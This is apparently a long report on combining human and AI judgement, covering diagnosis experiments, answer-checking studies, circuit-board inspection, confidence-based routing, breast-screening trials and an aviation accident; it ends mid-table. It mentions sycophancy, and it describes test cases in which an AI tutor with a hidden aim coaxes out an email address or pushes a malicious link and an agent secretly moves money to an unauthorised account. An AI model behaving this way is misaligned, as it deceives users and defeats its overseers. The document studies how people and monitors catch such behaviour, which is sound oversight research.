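In the doctor-first group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of transcripts. In the AI-first group, the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, so the researchers compared its list with answers that doctors in the other group had given to the same case. All three diagnoses appeared in 3% of these transcripts (1 of 29). For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% in the doctor-first group and 24% in the AI-first group. The difference for diagnoses is too large to dismiss, although the researchers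 ran this check after the trial, covered only two cases and used another AI model to match the diagnoses.

The doctor's answer therefore seems to have shaped the AI's, much as a computer's proposal shaped the pilots' plans. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may arise because people rate agreeable answers more highly during training. Sycophancy would raise the correlation c in the missed-error formula, because the AI would tend to repeat the doctor's errors. If three of the AI's five suggestions repeat the doctor's, only two are left for anything the doctor overlooked, and the doctor may take the three repeated diagnoses as confirmation.

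So neither group tested fully independent duplication. In the AI-first group the doctor had seen the AI's answer, and in the doctor-first group the AI had seen the doctor's. A designer could fix this by sending the case to the AI without the doctor's answer and combining the two answers afterwards. Withholding the doctor's answer is evidently a stronger safeguard than telling the model to ignore it.

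### Researching an answer after seeing it

People who oversee an AI system usually know its answer before they check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can still find its mistakes if they have time and access to the web. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what a person already believes.

The researchers recruited 106 freelancers and gave each one 48 two-choice questions, spread over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They were told that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

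Half of the participants received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. Participants with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without checking. The list may not have helped because many of its questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

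Searching the web changed participants' minds, often in the wrong direction, because they came to trust the AI's answer more even when it was wrong. They moved further towards correct answers than incorrect ones, so searching had some value, but it made the errors harder to correct. Offering later participants $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. In one of their questions, the AI had to choose between two Lojban translations that differed by a single word. Someone could look up the phrase for "at the funeral", find that the AI had explained it correctly and feel reassured, although both translations contained that phrase. In the fuel example, a pilot who checked only the program's subtraction would be reassured in the same way.

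Another possible explanation is that, on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, the web may mislead even people who have never seen the AI's answer. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed a large, randomly assigned group that researched the questions without AI. Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people and did not assign them at random.

Those ten also averaged 73%, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for the group that saw only the AI's answer. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have pulled people's scores towards the AI's 75%, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones.

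This suggests that an organisation may lose accuracy when its checkers read the AI's answer first. Suppose that someone researching alone is right 73% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated. At least one of them would be right on 93% of the questions. They would disagree on 38.5%, and if someone settled 70% of those disagreements correctly, the final accuracy would be about 82%. Their errors are probably related, so the real figure would be lower, but there is still room to improve on the accuracy of both of Recchia's main groups.

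### Questioning the AI and hearing both sides

In their other experiment, which was closer to joint work, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each discuss four questions with GPT-3.5. Participants could ask it for facts, question its reasoning or restart the conversation. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it the questions directly.

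Half of these participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others on questions where the model's own answer was wrong, but their overall advantage, 73% to 69%, was too small to be reliable. The result on those questions comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is worth repeating before anyone bases a procedure on it. Layton and colleagues' untested idea of showing pilots the best route on each side of a storm would work in much the same way, because it does not give people a single default.

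The researchers then read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew out contradictions or put the answer together from several replies. In 20 others, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. Some of this error detection therefore depended on the model's inconsistency. People would have fewer clues if a model made the same mistake every time and defended it coherently.

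### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Seeing a machine's answer can affect how carefully people look as well as what they conclude. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) measured how carefully students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. A program blurred each image except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students examined and for how long.

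Some students worked alone. The others checked boards that they believed a robotic arm had already inspected, with red marks around the defects. They had to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any mistaken marks. The robot's inspections were staged, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first 240 images but left out five of the 24 in the last 80.

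This is sequential duplication. Both partners inspect the whole board, but the robot goes first and the person sees its results. The person edits the robot's marks directly, so there is no separate reconciliation step.

Students working alone found an average of 4.23 (85%) of the five defects that the robot missed, while those working after the robot found 3.30 (66%). Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each image, so monitoring inspection times would not have revealed the problem. They also uncovered about the same area and gave similar ratings for their effort, performance and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students working after the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

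The statistical evidence is moderate. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, which makes the one-sided test easier to defend, but the final sample had only 42 students and the comparison is based on five defects.

It is also unclear whether this was social loafing. The students who followed the robot had gone through 240 images with no unmarked defects, while those working alone had been finding defects all along. People may become worse at spotting something they have stopped expecting. A fairer comparison would give people working alone a long run of flawless boards before the five defects. If rarity is the cause, a factory could plant known defects to keep its inspectors alert. If people are leaving the work to the robot, recording what each inspector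 finds might help more.

A better machine could make people less attentive. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of human pairs, notes that earlier experiments found no social loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable. People sometimes worked harder when the partner was poor.

The second inspection was still useful. The robot missed five of the 96 defects, or 5.2%. If the students left its correct marks in place, the pair missed 1.7 on average, or 1.8%, whereas students working alone missed about 20% of all defects. If the students working after the robot had been as attentive as the solo group, the pair would have missed 0.8%. Working after the robot therefore roughly doubled the number of defects that both missed, though from a very low level. Cymek and colleagues do not report any false marks by the robot, so we can't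 tell from the experiment how readily people would have removed them.

### Letting confidence choose between two answers

If people are influenced by an AI's answer, an organisation could have people and the AI answer separately, then use a rule to choose between their answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested such rules on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some questions required factual research, science or logic, and others were about long stories. For three of the sources, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and judged whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

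About 420 online workers answered the questions, with at least three people on each one. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence. The researchers generally used the most common human answer and the most common AI answer to each question. They set aside 300 simple factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the rest to tune their rules and tested the rules on the remaining 952.

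On those 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The simplest rule used the AI's answer if the AI's confidence was above a threshold and the human answer otherwise. A stricter version switched to the human answer only if the people were also confident. The best rules scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was much too small to distinguish this gain from chance.

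There was not much for a rule to find. On only 8.9% of the questions was the AI wrong and the human majority right. If that figure and the overall scores describe the same questions, the rest of the overlap follows:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

A rule that always chose the correct answer when either the human or the AI had it would have scored about 78%, because both were wrong on 22.2% of the questions. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 15.6%, and the rule could have scored about 84%. The overlap in their errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29 in the missed-error formula. Much of it probably exists because some questions are hard for everyone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the AI scored 19.3% and the people 12.5%.

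The true overlap may differ somewhat. The people could use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, so some of their errors may have come from the same kind of model. They were also not specialists, and a chemist would presumably make different mistakes on the chemistry questions.

Xu and colleagues found more promising patterns in particular sets:

- Among the factual research questions, the 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong all needed only a single lookup. The AI did better when an answer depended on several linked facts.
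- In conversations with an AI tutor that had a hidden aim, people noticed attempts at social manipulation, such as coaxing out someone's email address. The AI was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links.
- In records of AI agents at work, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI caught small deviations in routine operations, such as a wrong payment amount.

These patterns suggest a rule based on the type of question, not on confidence, which would be a form of split tasks. But the researchers noticed the patterns in only a few questions, after seeing the results, so they would need to test the rule on new questions.

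### Why confidence missed the right questions

For the questions about deception, the AI's confidence carried almost no information about whether its answers were correct. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher confidence about half the time, no better than chance, whichever of 39 confidence measures the researchers used. No confidence threshold can work in this case, and recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because correct and incorrect answers still look alike.

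With all eight sets combined, including those on deception, confidence was more informative, and the best measure ranked the correct answer higher about 80% of the time. Routing still gained little, because the rule needs to find questions that the AI gets wrong and people get right, and the AI's confidence can help only to identify those the AI gets wrong. When GPT-5-mini was unsure, the question was often hard for people too.

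The researchers examined 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI got 37.7% of them right and the human majority got 35.2%, so passing all of them to people would have lowered the score slightly. A perfect rule for choosing which questions to pass on would have raised the score to 53.3%. People could therefore have corrected some of the AI's errors, but its low confidence didn't show which ones.

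A doctor's practice has the same problem when people review only the scans or test results that the AI is unsure about. Those may be the cases that nobody can interpret well. The AI may also make confident mistakes that a person would have recognised at once, but nobody reviews them.

### Showing people the AI's two best guesses

Xu and colleagues had 46 other people answer the same 122 questions after reading the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This gives up the independence of the human answers in the hope of improving them.

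| | Unaided | With the AI's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 questions, individual answers | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| 46 questions the AI had answered correctly | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| 76 questions the AI had answered incorrectly | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions, majority answer | 35.2% | 38.5% |

Showing people the AI's suggestions raised their individual accuracy by about ten points, to just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions that the AI had answered correctly. On the others, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

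When the AI was wrong, participants adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Those answers were right in 22% of cases, presumably because one of the two suggestions was sometimes correct when the AI's final answer was not. Participants who rejected the suggestion were right 28.9% of the time. They also tended to favour the answer that came first on the screen, even when the other was correct.

The bottom row of the table shows that AI suggestions almost eliminated the benefit of majority voting. Without suggestions, taking a majority vote raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%, because people made different mistakes and the majority could outvote them. With suggestions, it raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%, probably because people who read the same two answers started to make the same mistakes. An organisation that already pools several independent opinions might therefore gain much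 less from AI suggestions than a study of individuals would imply.

The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easy to check. With a suggested answer to a question about a long story, people knew what to look for when they went back to the text. The suggestions did the most harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions. A careful person could solve these alone, but a suggested answer let people skip the work. Checking such an answer may require redoing ten steps of logic, while the students in Skitka's study only had to compare the computer's message with the gauges.

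### Splitting a question into parts

In a further condition, GPT-5-mini split each of these questions into subtasks, almost nine on average, and answered them. People had to give their own answers to those on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total. The AI then combined everything into a final answer. This table counts correct majority answers:

| Type of question | Number of questions | People unaided | Split into subtasks | AI alone |
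|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual research | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logic and other reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

Splitting a task into subtasks worked when the subtasks were independent. For example, a factual question might ask which politician took up a post in the year that two other events occurred. People could look up the uncertain facts one at a time, and the AI could connect them. The factual questions are the best evidence of cooperation here, since people answered almost half of the subtasks and the team did better than either people or the AI alone. For the long stories, the AI kept more than 99% of the subtasks, and the team only matched the AI's score when working alone.

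Splitting science questions into subtasks often led to wrong answers because the subtasks depended on each other. A chemist identifying a molecule, for example, may need to consider several measurements together, since an answer that fits one can be incompatible with another. On some of these questions, the AI answered every subtask with high confidence and passed none to people, but its final answer was wrong. The final step did not check whether the subtask answers were consistent with each other.

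Participants got none of the 17 deception questions right. They only had to say whether an AI's behaviour was suspicious, so guessing at random would have got about half right. The score of zero suggests that many of the final answers didn't address the question. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

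The AI alone had judged 14 of these 17 correctly, so splitting the task introduced errors that the AI had not made on its own. A person given a gardening subtask could answer it perfectly and still have no chance of catching the deception. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to create subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. The second option would restore some joint work, because the person would see both the whole problem and the AI's view of it.

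When the task was split, participants' accuracy depended less on whether the AI was right. Xu and colleagues think splitting avoided overreliance because participants didn't see the model's answers. But they also describe an interface that shows the AI's proposed answer beside each subtask, so it isn't clear that hiding the answers was the reason.

### Why fact-checking produced synergy

An earlier fact-checking study had a better result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that combining human and AI judgements scored 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. Xu and colleagues, whose project Jain also directed, report these figures and used them as the starting point for their own study. The combination gave people targeted assistance because simply showing them the AI's output had often been ineffective.

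Two differences probably explain most of the contrast. First, people were about seven points less accurate than the AI in Jain's study, but 19 points less accurate in Xu's. When the gap is smaller, switching to the human answer is less risky, so a rule can do it more often. Second, Jain and colleagues studied a single kind of task, whereas Xu's overall score includes tasks on which the confidence rules gained nothing, such as questions about long stories, even though the researchers tuned the thresholds separately for each type of question.

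Xu's results on factual research questions support this explanation. The simplest confidence rule raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, close to the gain that Jain and colleagues found. It corrected three of the AI's 24 errors, or about 12%, and Jain's combination removed about 13%. An improvement of three questions could be luck, but the similarity suggests that this approach suits fact-checking better than it suits the other tasks.

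The people in Xu's study had an advantage on these questions because they could search the web, while the AI answered from what it had learned in training, so the two could make different errors. This synergy is fragile, because a model with a search tool might find the same pages. Recchia and colleagues make a related point about a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people alone. They suspect that on factual questions, people answered what they already knew and otherwise deferred to the model. That works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

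These experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5-mini, and stronger models have since appeared. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors for people to correct and makes the remaining ones harder to pick out. In the test portion of the simple factual questions that Xu and colleagues set aside, for example, GPT-5-mini got three of 180 wrong and the human majority got 33 wrong. Even if the majority had been right on all three of the AI's errors, only three of its 36 disagreements with the AI would have been justified. Whoever settled those disagreements would have made the combination less accurate than the AI alone by wrongly overruling it just four times, even after correcting all three errors.

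## Breast-screening trials that combine radiologists and AI in different ways

Many breast-screening programmes use a system called double reading, which predates AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, without knowing each other's verdict. If both find nothing, the woman gets the all-clear. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists discuss the scan at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall her for further tests. British programmes call this step arbitration. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* describes double reading with arbitration as standard practice in more than 27 European countries and reports that it increases the number of cancers found by 6–15%. It requires two radiologists for every scan, though, and many programmes don't have enough.

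Double reading duplicates a task and then reconciles the results, so the AI's role in that process matters. Large studies have used AI to replace one of the two readers, to decide how many people read a scan, or to flag a scan only when a radiologist has found nothing. None of these studies tests joint work, because the radiologist and the AI never develop a reading together.

A cancer that everyone missed at screening shows up only later, often as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. A study that stops at the screening result can therefore compare how many cancers each arrangement found, but not how many it missed.

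### Three places to put the AI

In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI was a third independent reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women screened at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists read each scan as usual and a commercial program scored it, each without access to the other two results. If any of the three flagged the scan, two radiologists discussed it in a consensus meeting, where they could see the AI's score and the areas it had outlined.

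Two radiologists and the AI read every scan, so Dembrower and colleagues could count the cancers that each combination of readers would have flagged. The two radiologists flagged 250, one radiologist and the AI 261, the AI alone 246, and all three together 269.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI scored each scan before any radiologist read it. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). In the AI group, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, the highest score, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists, so their readings were not independent of it. If the only radiologist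 assigned to a scan dismissed a highlighted finding, no second radiologist looked at the scan.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI program tagged 57% of the scans as normal, and radiologists who used it could see the tag before they started reading. If a radiologist called a scan normal but the program had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

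So the radiologist saw the tag before making a judgement and the alert afterwards, the two orders that the diagnosis experiments compared. Eisemann and colleagues think the late alert limits automation bias. They suggest that the same bias may make the early tag useful, because a radiologist who has seen "normal" may be less likely to recall a healthy woman.

The table gives the main results. For ScreenTrustCAD, "with AI" means one radiologist and the AI.

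| | ScreenTrustCAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Same women, different sets of readers | Women assigned at random | Radiologists chose when to use the AI |
| Women analysed | 55,581 | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | 4.5 and 4.7 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 5.7 and 6.7 (adjusted) |
| Recalls per 1,000, without and with AI | 4% fewer with AI | 19.4 and 20.9 | 38.3 and 37.4 (adjusted) |
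| Radiologists' readings | Half as many first readings | 44% fewer | No direct comparison |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, without and with AI | Follow-up pending in 2025 | 1.76 and 1.55 | Follow-up pending in 2025 |

These columns can't show how the three workflows rank, because no trial has randomly assigned women to different workflows among the three. The Stockholm study included women from the age of 40, while the German study included only those aged 50 to 69. Even without AI, the German sites recalled about twice as many women as the MASAI sites.

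The programs differ too, as do versions of the same program. In a later retrospective comparison, the version used in the MASAI trial gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist reads a mammogram without the top score, so a software update could change the results even if the workflow stayed the same.

### What lies behind the extra cancers

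ScreenTrustCAD's figure of 261 probably somewhat overstates how many cancers one radiologist and the AI would find together. If the first radiologist missed a cancer but the second radiologist and the AI both flagged it, the study credited that cancer to the pairing of the first radiologist and the AI. In a clinic that used only that pair, the consensus meeting would have known only of the AI's flag, and the Stockholm meetings dismissed nearly all scans that only the AI had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues had also set the AI's threshold so that, in older scans, this pairing found 2% more cancers than two radiologists, so they had partly chosen the size of the gain in advance.

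PRAIM's finding that AI increased cancer detection without increasing recalls depends on a statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult scans. This left a higher share of the cancers in the group without AI. The researchers had not expected this and had to replace their original analysis. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women, against 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. After adjustment, the gap in detection was wider and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls than the other group. Several other methods supported the increase in detection, including a check in which a pretend intervention had almost no effect, as it should.

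MASAI needed no such repair, and it is the only one of the three trials with results on interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the first completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then counted the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rates were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The ratio was 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's test of showing that AI support was not more than 20% worse, but it did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

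Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. These percentages match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. This measure rises with every extra cancer found at screening, whether or not that cancer would have been diagnosed before the next round. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and some of the difference may be chance.

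The worry about harmless cancers is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. In PRAIM, screening with AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of that increase, and the rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The MASAI figures are more reassuring because about 70% of the extra cancers were invasive and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

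### Catching what the AI missed

None of these totals shows how often people corrected the AI, but some of the counts allow a rough answer.

In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI missed 23 of the 269 known cancers. The first radiologist, who couldn't see the AI's reading, flagged 15 of those 23, or about two-thirds, which is good evidence that their errors differed. The true share is lower, because the 269 exclude any cancer that all three readers missed. The AI also flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed.

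In PRAIM, the AI missed some cancers by tagging the scans as normal. Radiologists found 20 of these cancers in the group with AI and 25 in the group without, where nobody saw the tags. Because the group with AI had far more scans tagged normal, the rates differ more than the counts, at 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000 tagged scans. The lower rate with AI would be expected if the tag made radiologists less watchful and led to omission errors.

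The evidence for that is thin, however. If the tag made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about one time in 15. Radiologists may also have switched to their usual software when a tagged scan looked odd, which would put more of the cancers in the group without AI. Those who saw the tag did not clearly pass more scans as normal. They sent about 5% of tagged scans to a consensus meeting, as the other group did, and recalled slightly more of the women.

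Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the scans tagged normal, radiologists would have 57% less to read and recalls would fall by 15%, while the number of cancers found would hardly change. In the AI group, 1,905 women had been recalled despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. That is one in 95, compared with about one in seven among all recalls in that group.

On these numbers, the case for dropping the second look is strong, but doing so would turn duplicated tasks into split tasks. The AI alone would read the scans of more than half of the women, and a fault introduced by a new X-ray machine or a software update could go unnoticed until interval cancers began to accumulate. Having radiologists read a random sample of the tagged scans would restore some protection with little extra work, though cancers are so rare among them that the sample would have to be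 large.

### How consensus meetings treat a flag from the AI

A flag helps only if the people who settle the disagreement act on it. In 2025, Dembrower's team published a further analysis of ScreenTrustCAD that covered 54,991 women and sorted the scans by who had flagged them. The first and last columns come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the middle column is their product.

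| Who flagged the scan | Recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged scans | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 10 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 5 | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 14 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 97 | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 282 | 34.2% |

The meetings recalled three times as many women flagged by one radiologist alone as women flagged by the AI alone, but found half as many cancers per flag among the radiologist's flags. When two radiologists agreed to flag a woman, the meeting recalled her more than half the time, though hardly any of the women recalled this way had cancer. Two radiologists may tend to worry about the same harmless shadows, which would be a correlated error that a different kind of reader could correct.

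Dembrower's team concluded that radiologists seem to rely less on the AI than on a colleague, and that this may hide part of the AI's benefit. They also suggested that the AI may instead flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. The setting could matter too, because the radiologist who flagged a scan was sometimes in the meeting and could argue for it, while the AI provided only a score and an outline.

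The figures can't show that the meetings dismissed many real cancers. The 22% applies only to the AI flags that the radiologists found convincing, and the flags they dismissed may have been much weaker. If the meetings had picked out exactly the right 4.6%, the table would look the same. Only follow-up of the women whose flags were dismissed can show whether the meetings missed many cancers, and in 2025 the team was still waiting for it.

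A second study, GEMINI, found nearly the same pattern. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI sent 1,345 extra scans to senior readers for another look. They recalled 55 of the women (4.1%), of whom 11 (20%) had cancer. They reviewed about 90% of the scans at least as fast as a routine mammogram. The paper takes this as a sign that experienced readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. That may well be right, but readers would also be quick if they had stopped taking the flags seriously.

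### Dismissed flags that turned out to be cancer

Researchers can find out how many dismissals were mistakes by using old scans from women whose later history they know. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, did this with scans from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, most of whom had more than three years of follow-up. They compared the two original readers with the original first reader paired with a Google program. When a centre's rules called for arbitration, two readers from a present-day group of 22 looked at the scan and decided whether to recall the woman.

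Of these women, 723 had a cancer that was found at the original screening, appeared before the next round, or was found at the next round. The cancer counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 403 | 473 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
| Women without cancer flagged before arbitration | 8.7% | 11.8% |
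| Women without cancer recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Before arbitration, the pairing with AI had flagged 70 more cancers than the pairing without AI. After arbitration, the difference was nine, small enough to be chance. The AI had flagged many cancers that would otherwise appear between screening rounds or at the next round, but the arbitrators dismissed most of them. The arithmetic of duplicated tasks predicts this effect when the partner who caught the error is often overruled during reconciliation.

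Warren and colleagues counted 93 cancers that the AI had flagged but the arbitrators dismissed. The original screening had found 13 of these, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. The arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. About 96% of the roughly 2,400 dismissals were therefore correct, but around one in 26 of the dismissed women had or later developed cancer, compared with one in 63 of all the women in the study.

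Not all 93 cases were real chances to find a cancer early. For 84 of them, other experts had marked where the cancer was. In 36 of these, the AI had outlined only the wrong places, so it had correctly flagged the woman but had not located her cancer. In 24 it had outlined the cancer and nothing else, and in the other 24 it had found a cancer but had also marked other areas or missed a second tumour. Even with a correct outline, further tests at the time might not have detected a cancer that surfaced three years later.

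Warren's study also provides the best available evidence against relying on simulated arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's program on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. When its researchers simulated replacing the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. When Warren's readers did the arbitration themselves, it rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, or about 3%. The women came from different sets of centres, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that people don't arbitrate as the simulation assumed.

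The readers in Warren's study knew that they were being studied and that their decisions would not affect anyone's care, so they may have been more or less cautious than in a clinic. The British programme screens women every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear than in countries that screen every year or two.

### The work of settling disagreements

Replacing a reader with AI saves less time than it seems to, because the AI disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other. In Warren's study, the replacement halved the number of first readings but raised arbitrations by 53%. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that reviewed every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that overall reading time would fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.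 With that assumption, their counts seem to give a reduction of about 34%, close to the 32% in the simulation.

These extra meetings are also hard to do well. Of the 8,732 scans that Warren's readers arbitrated, 93% came from women without cancer, so arbitrators may be tempted to dismiss flags out of habit.

Readers had sound reasons to overrule the AI. Google's program analyzed only the current mammogram, while the arbitrators could often compare it with earlier ones and see that a suspicious spot had not changed in years. GEMINI's readers dismissed more than half of their extra scans after looking at earlier images. But a spot that looks stable can still be cancer. Three-quarters of the 93 overruled cancers had earlier images available, compared with about half of all scans that went to arbitration in the AI arm. If Google's program also used earlier images, it might flag fewer scans and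 its flags might be more persuasive. The program in PRAIM already used earlier images when they were available.

PRAIM's alerts show how differently people may respond when the AI flags fewer scans. The program limited alerts to the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers. That is about 91 cancers for every 1,000 alerts, whereas ScreenTrustCAD's meetings found 10 for every 1,000 scans that only the AI had flagged. The comparison slightly favors PRAIM, since an alert meant only that one radiologist had called the scan normal, and the other may have flagged it. For the same reason, Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the benefit when they write that all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that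 radiologists rejected.

A stricter threshold misses some cancers, but perhaps not many. GEMINI's researchers simulated one that would have sent 896 extra scans to the senior readers instead of 1,345 and still flagged 10 of the 11 additional cancers. As a complementary change, Warren and colleagues suggest sending women whose scans the AI rates as very suspicious straight to further tests, without arbitration. That would prevent arbitrators from dismissing the AI's strongest flags, but it would also remove the step at which people caught about three-quarters of its false alarms.

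## Accident reports and work logs

The screening trials could count missed cancers because doctors eventually diagnosed many of them, but accident investigators have no such count. They start with one failure and work backwards, often second by second, to establish what each person and machine did and what information was available to each. Their reports are good evidence of how a failure unfolded, but they can't show how often an arrangement fails, because nobody investigates the flights on which the same arrangement worked. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a mistake look more obvious than it was at the time.

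Reports that people file about their own errors can miss most of them. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. Barker estimated that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year, compared with 36 filed reports. Complete logs of a team's work also cover the uneventful hours, but they reveal an error only if somebody noticed it.

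### Two answers to one conflict

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the final minutes from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft. TCAS first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger continues, the systems on the two aircraft issue coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller and TCAS therefore had duplicated tasks, with each looking for conflicts and working out a solution without access to the other's.

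| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
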